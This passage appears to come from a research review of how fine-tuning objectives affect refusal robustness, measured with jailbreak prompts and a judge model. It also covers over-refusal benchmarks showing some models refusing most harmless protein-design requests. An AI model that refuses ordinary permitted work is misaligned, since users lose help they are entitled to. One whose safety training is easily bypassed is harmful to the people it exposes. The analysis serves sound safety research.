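Conditional training is the method that reduced toxicity most in the 2023 pretraining experiments. Inoculation prompting rests on the idea that a model which sees bad behaviour only when a prompt asks for it will not learn to behave that way unasked. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a preference term to the SFT loss. (The usual version compares odds instead of probabilities.)

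SFT, conditional training and inoculation prompting all minimise forward KL, but their targets differ because their prompts differ. The KL-penalised objective adds a reverse KL term towards the starting model. DPO is usually classed as mode-seeking, though researchers disagree about this, and ORPO combines mass-covering and mode-seeking losses.

To test refusals, Vennemeyer and colleagues sent the trained models harmful requests using five standard kinds of prompt written in advance to get past safety training. They used the StrongREJECT judge, as in the repeated-question experiment, to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

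### Small and large training budgets

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives differed little, and results depended more on the model family. By 400,000 tokens, results had begun to group by objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that models trained with SFT and DPO lost the most resistance to attacks, and those trained with ORPO lost the least. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, 8.7% of attacks succeeded against the ORPO version of Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, 9.3% of attacks succeeded and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

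The divide between mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives does not predict this pattern. If mode-seeking training made refusals brittle, DPO should have done clearly worse than SFT, but the two behaved alike. ORPO, which combines a likelihood loss with a preference loss, should have fallen between them but did better than both.

A questionnaire on narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic attitudes grouped the objectives differently, though SFT and DPO again had similar results. Agreement with these attitudes rose at the largest budgets under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably under ORPO or the KL penalty. Inoculation prompting therefore seemed to protect refusals without keeping the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

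### Averages that fit the account poorly

Vennemeyer and colleagues also averaged the results for Llama-3.1-8B over all five kinds of attack and all training budgets. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with 95% intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
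| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional training | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On the three tasks other than GSM8K, no two objectives differ by more than 1.6 points and all the intervals overlap, so any real effect on these averages comes from GSM8K.

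On GSM8K, the KL-penalised model has the highest average, and its interval lies entirely above the one for SFT. Yet the paper describes the penalty as consistently moderating the loss of resistance. It also describes SFT and DPO as consistently more vulnerable, although they have the second- and third-lowest averages. If every objective started level and SFT then got worse fastest, SFT should have one of the highest averages. This mismatch may arise partly because the clearest figure, in which SFT and DPO rise most steeply, covers only one kind of attack. The ranking would then depend on the kind of attack.

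ORPO's advantage at the end of training is also small. Its figure at 800,000 tokens is 8.7%, only 0.6 points lower than inoculation prompting's, and its accuracy is 13.5 points lower. That 8.7% is also higher than ORPO's average of 6.8%, so if the two figures are comparable, ORPO slowed the loss of resistance but did not stop it.

The judge scores how much an answer would help with the harmful request, so a model that has become worse at answering questions in general can look safer. This may have favoured ORPO, which had learned the mathematics less well. Judges from the same family also raised many false alarms on other attacks, so gaps of two or three points between objectives could partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

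### What differed besides the objective

The training data for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers to reject, while the data for SFT and the KL-penalised objective included none. The gap between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the additional safety data. A fairer test would add refusals of the same harmful requests to the SFT examples. DPO and ORPO are easier to compare because both used unsafe answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that ORPO's likelihood term anchors the model while DPO lets it drift.

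Even that comparison depends on what the DPO runs computed, because the printed DPO loss leaves out the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model already favours the preferred answer by 20 nats. Standard DPO starts with half the maximum gradient weight on a pair, whichever answer the starting model favours. The printed version starts at 12% on this pair, because the model's existing preference lowers the weight as if it had been learned in training. If the starting model instead favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, the printed version starts at 88%. The formula may only be shorthand for a standard implementation, but if the code matches it, the experiment is weak evidence about DPO as other developers use it.

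The printed ORPO loss is also puzzling, because it implies that ORPO should have behaved almost exactly like SFT. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the preference term a weight of 0.05, so by their formula it can push at most 5% as hard as the likelihood term. Once the model favours the preferred answer by 5 nats, that falls to about 0.03%. A chat model that already refuses harmful requests probably favours a refusal by at least that much.

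So should the KL-penalised objective, whose coefficient was only 0.001. Take a correct token whose probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 during training, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. The likelihood loss still pushes the token's score up with a strength of 0.2, while the penalty pushes it down with a strength of about 0.0003. A penalty that weak hardly restrains the model. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would reward the model for drifting. This is probably a misprint, since the KL-penalised models' questionnaire answers stayed stable.)

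Unless the code scaled these terms differently, SFT, ORPO and the KL penalty were nearly the same objective, yet their averages on GSM8K range from 6.8% to 11.5%. Differences of that size might then come from the unsafe answers or from chance variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would measure that variation.

### Teaching refusals instead of keeping them

ORPO did badly in an experiment where the model had not yet learned to refuse. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, took LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions and trained it further with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO. KTO, a relative of DPO, learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The training data mixed general instructions with safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF.

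A larger model judged the answers, and on safety it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer at temperature 1. The training did not use the BeaverTails or DataAdvisor collections. The last column averages factual accuracy over three unfamiliar sets of harmless tasks. For two sets, accuracy is the percentage of answers judged at least as factual as a reference answer. For the third, a summarisation task, it is the percentage of summaries that a separate classifier scored as factual.

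| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | BeaverTails (%) | DataAdvisor (%) | Factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 71 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 72 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 77 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 78 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 75 |

The SFT row is a baseline, since that model had no safety examples. Among the other four, PPO and DPO refused unfamiliar harmful requests most reliably, and ORPO, the only one with a likelihood term, did worst. The judge rarely flagged any of the four for refusing harmless requests. These results count against the idea that mode-seeking objectives produce brittle refusals, although the harmful requests were unfamiliar rather than disguised.

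The order changes between models. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2, leaving out PPO, DPO gave harmful answers to 42% of requests in both unfamiliar collections, while KTO gave them to 16% or 17%. ORPO again did worst, at 48% and 60%. The methods also used different learning rates and penalty strengths, so even a consistent order could not be attributed to the loss alone.

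DPO and KTO scored highest on factual accuracy. PPO's rank is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists higher scores for it on the same tests. The methods barely differed in overall diversity. All five models scored between 0.47 and 0.48 when averaged over four test sets, although the usual labels would predict less variety from PPO and DPO than from SFT. But one of the score's three components, which compares answers by meaning, showed less variety after every method except ORPO.

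Janiak and colleagues suggest that the likelihood term in ORPO's loss may explain why ORPO generalised poorly. Vennemeyer and colleagues use the same term to explain why it was robust. Both could be right if the term keeps a model close to its starting point, because that would preserve LLaMA-7B's initial willingness to answer harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B's initial refusal to answer them. ORPO's low mathematics accuracy fits this explanation, as does Janiak and colleagues' finding that its answers stayed closest to the original model's in conciseness. Measuring each trained model's KL divergence from its starting point on harmful requests would test this explanation.

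DPO's effect on refusals also depends on what the preference pairs contain. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), safety training with DPO left models the least vulnerable in most settings, both before and after harmless fine-tuning, although attacks could still become much more successful after the harmless fine-tuning. But in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary human preferences between chatbot replies lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by an average of 9.1 percentage points from the SFT checkpoint. The drop was 6.8 points when the last part of pretraining had included safety data.

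### Reinforcement learning and the learning rate

The six objectives did not include RL with a reward for correct answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 25 percentage points after SFT on reasoning tasks and fell by an average of 3 points after RL. The SFT models came from other teams and had different training data, so the averages do not isolate the effect of the objective.

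Before further training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.9% of 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails. After RL on mathematics, it did so for 15.7%. Two SFT models built on it gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3%. RL therefore weakened refusals on this test too, though less than SFT did. The gap between the two SFT models is about twice the gap between the safer one and the RL model, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters at least as much as the objective.

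The learning rate may also explain why models lose refusals. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the cause is often poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully.

However, gentler training can limit how well a model learns the new task. *DataRx* (2026) found that higher learning rates generally gave better accuracy on that task. It suggests that earlier studies understated the danger to refusals because they used low learning rates and models with unusually strong safety training. Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off for forgetting in general. Lowering the learning rate during SFT made the model forget less, but it did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes through the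 data.

Vennemeyer and colleagues used one learning rate for all six objectives, but the same rate can change a model much more under one loss than under another. Janiak and colleagues, for instance, trained ORPO at eight times the rate they used for DPO. Comparing models at equal task accuracy would be fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of training tokens.

### The first few words of an answer

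Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain brittle refusals without reference to either divergence. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which usually open a refusal. As a result, little suppresses harmful text once an answer has begun in some other way. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

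Qi and colleagues' explanation applies to both SFT and RL. SFT examples rarely start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model never learns to recover. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful answer, so there is almost nothing harmful later in the answer for training to penalise. They made refusals more robust by adding examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal. They also reduced the damage from later fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first few tokens.

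The depth of safety training can also change while the objective remains a form of DPO. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of DPO that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The models were also better at resisting attacks that get past the opening words.

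## Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. The committing claim predicts a milder failure, in which mode-seeking training makes refusal an all-or-nothing habit and the model refuses harmless requests too. Both RL and likelihood training can cause this, and with either method, how often it happens depends strongly on the training data.

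### Questions that only sound dangerous

One example of over-refusal in *OR-Bench* (2024) is a model declining to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for. *XSTest* (2023), the first benchmark devoted to the problem, has 250 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". It attributes false refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

Most leading models now pass that test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for six of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. The full version has 450 prompts, including both harmless questions and harmful lookalikes. A model that scores 0.96 has mishandled about 18 prompts. If all of them were harmless, it refused 7% of the harmless prompts.

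Models still differ on harder tests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to three kinds of target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. One harmless request asks for a protein that binds to the human protein EGFR. In May 2026, 19 models responded to every request five times. They also responded to 15 separate requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. The table shows results for seven of the models.

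| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Highest-risk research requests refused (%) | Clearly harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

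Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless requests, but some of these, like Mistral Large 3, refused almost nothing. Grok 4.20 best separated the harmless requests from the highest-risk ones. That ranking counts every refusal of a highest-risk request as correct, although those requests also described legitimate research.

Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Among the 2024 and 2025 models in its ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21% of the harmless prompts and had a risk score of 13 out of 100, while DeepSeek R1 refused 0.5% and scored 74. Lower refusal rates did not always come with higher risk, however. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning refused 1.9% of the harmless prompts and had a risk score of 25, compared with 13.2% and 30 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

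### Refusals that come from outside the model

The developers combine several training objectives, so none of these rates can be attributed to a single one. Some of the refusals may not come from the model. In the protein tests, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues interpret the high refusal rate as a property of Anthropic's whole service, which may include filters before or after the model. For clearly harmful requests, all the refusals by Anthropic's models came from such filters.

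Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, gives results without the additional production safeguards. The model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive topics when it received them directly, and 0.34% when it also received the claude.ai system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The same prompt raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.7% to 99.5%. Instructions can therefore change how a model responds to both harmless and harmful requests without further training.

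### Too many safety examples

Experiments on open models show the effect of training more clearly. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions for which the researchers read its answers.

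Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the total, reduced harmfulness substantially and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the total, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower, but exaggerated caution is clearly common at that level.

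Bianchi and colleagues observed over-refusal after SFT, a mass-covering method, so it does not require a mode-seeking objective. They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose 100 training prompts contain the word "kill". Eighty are harmful and are answered with refusals, 20 are harmless and are answered helpfully, and the model cannot tell which are which. As with calibration, SFT leads the model to match these proportions, so it refuses 80% of the harmless prompts, while RL with a right-or-wrong reward leads it to refuse them all. If only 20 of the prompts are harmful and 80 are harmless, the model refuses 20% of the time after SFT and never refuses after RL, even when the request is harmful.

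The committing claim is therefore partly right, since a right-or-wrong reward pushes an uncertain model towards always refusing or never refusing. But the data determine which extreme it reaches, and sampling settings can also push a model towards an extreme after SFT. Bianchi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two tokens to the tenth power. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to 1.

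Later experiments confirm how much the data matter. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports an extreme case in which five models were trained only on refusals.

Three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Mixing harmless examples into the training data reduced these refusals. When *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* raised their share from 70% to 95%, the model ALLaM's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28.1% to 17.7%, while its refusals of harmful ones fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell during training. In a run with 70% harmless examples, ALLaM refused 39.9% of them at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200.

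The kind of harmless example can matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies the cues in harmful training prompts that trigger refusals, then builds harmless examples around the same cues. Training with 248 of these examples caused much less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The same pattern appeared in RL with automatically checked rewards, so the method's benefit does not depend on the likelihood loss.

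### A reward for answers that help safely

OpenAI changed the reward as well as the examples. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Their replacement scores the answer. During RL, one reward model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

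$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it refuses with good reasons and offers useful alternatives. The table uses invented numbers to show how four possible answers to a risky chemistry question might score.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
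| General explanation only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A model that committed entirely to the highest-scoring answer would always give the general explanation. Mode-seeking training therefore leads to an all-or-nothing choice only if the reward favours such a choice.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two pairs of models. The controlled pair shared an architecture and pretraining data and differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 (trained with refusals) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained with safe completions), also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written each answer.

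| Human judgement | Controlled pair, refusals (%) | Controlled pair, safe completions (%) | o3 (%) | GPT-5 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

Safe completions also reduced the share of answers that reviewers put in the worst safety category, by 33% in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the proportional drop in moderately or highly harmful answers was even larger when measured across all answers.

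On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the controlled pair differed most in safety on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Their safety was otherwise similar, except for a slight decline on openly malicious requests about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues attribute this decline to errors that were probably less severe.

The helpfulness scale has four grades, and a bare refusal gets the lowest. Safe completions raised the average grade on harmless requests by a small but statistically significant amount. They raised it by more than a full grade on malicious requests, because the model offered safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

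Both models in the controlled pair went through SFT and then RL, so the direction of the divergence cannot explain the difference. The reward formula cannot explain all of it either, because the SFT examples also changed.

### Comparisons across objectives

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the divergence and then counted refusals of harmless requests. The experiment on multilingual self-distillation changed only the divergence, but it counted answers to harmful requests. Janiak and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO and found few refusals of harmless requests under any of them. This result counts against the committing claim, although the training settings also differed.

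*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a West African language, is also evidence against the claim. After SFT, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Further training with DPO, often classed as mode-seeking, lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper attributes the improvement to DPO's comparison of preferred refusals with rejected harmful answers. But such pairs alone would make refusals more likely, so they do not explain why the model refused fewer harmless requests. DPO was also an additional stage of training after SFT, so the study does not directly compare the two objectives.

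Preference pairs can target over-refusal explicitly. For harmless prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a helpful answer as the preferred one and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. SFT cannot directly mark the refusal as wrong.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares SFT, DPO and RL on the trade-off between safety and refusals, and reports that the SFT results depended more on the learning rate than on the training examples or the amount of computation. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also includes an SFT baseline, but it was trained on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may explain part of any gap between it and the other methods.

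### Asking the same question again

If training had fully committed a model to either refusing or answering each request, the model would make the same choice every time it received that request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests and four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

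| Model | Label changed in 5 answers at temperature 0 (%) | Label changed in 5 answers at temperature 1 (%) | Label changed in all 20 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labels from the judge. The changes at higher temperatures must include some of this noise too.

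A single different label among the 20 also counts as a change, which makes the models look more erratic than they are. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 23% chance of giving at least one different response in five tries. By a stricter measure, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers for only 7% to 12% of requests, so the models are consistent on most harmful requests. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied the most, probably because these requests are less clearly harmful.

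RefusalBench tested harmless requests, which Larsen did not, and its repeated samples suggest much less variation in the decisions Anthropic's models make on the same request. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made different decisions in only 6 of 703 matched trials, a number that would have been much higher if either model's decisions had varied often. Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 requests, 21 of them harmless. Its decisions differed from those of Opus 4.6 in 112 trials, close to the 115 that would result if all five trials of each of the 23 requests had switched. This consistency is weak evidence of a committed model, because a filter that checks the request would also make the same decision every time.

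### Two meanings of "brittle"

People may call a model's refusals brittle because it refuses a prompt in some samples and answers it in others, or because a small change of wording changes whether it refuses. Mode-seeking training should reduce the variation between samples, but it can make a model more sensitive to wording.

Yuan and colleagues use "brittle" to mean sensitive to wording. In their example, o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more malicious.

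A right-or-wrong reward can create such a sharp boundary. Suppose the model estimates a 49% chance that one wording of a request is harmful and a 51% chance for another. Refusing earns 1 point if the request is harmful, and answering earns 1 point if it is harmless. If the reference model refuses each wording half the time, the formulas for the two KL penalties give these refusal rates at the optimum.

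| Penalty | Penalty strength $\beta$ | Refusal rate at 49% (%) | Refusal rate at 51% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 45 | 55 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 45 | 55 |
| Reverse KL | 0.001 | under 0.01 | over 99.99 |
| Forward KL | 0.001 | 2 | 98 |

With the stronger penalty, the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, at nearly the same rate for both wordings of the request. With the weaker penalty, it almost always makes the same decision on a given wording, but a tiny change in wording reverses that decision. As with calibration and abstention, the penalty's strength matters far more than its direction.

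Likelihood training can also leave a model sensitive to wording. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased their safety examples as questions, such as how to break into a house, the model complied with harmful instructions more often than when they phrased the examples as instructions. The system prompt can also have a large effect on refusal rates. When Weidener and colleagues varied it on 36 of their requests, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

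An experiment can separate the two kinds of brittleness by sampling several answers to each of several wordings. If $p_i$ is the probability of refusing wording $i$, and the test uses each wording equally often, the total variance of the decision is

$$\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i$$

The first term measures how much a model's answers vary when the same wording is repeated, and the second measures how much its refusal rate varies between wordings. If the refusal rates for two wordings are 45% and 55%, the terms are 0.2475 and 0.0025. If the rates are 0% and 100%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a test that takes only one answer per wording cannot distinguish inconsistent answers to the same wording from sensitivity to wording.
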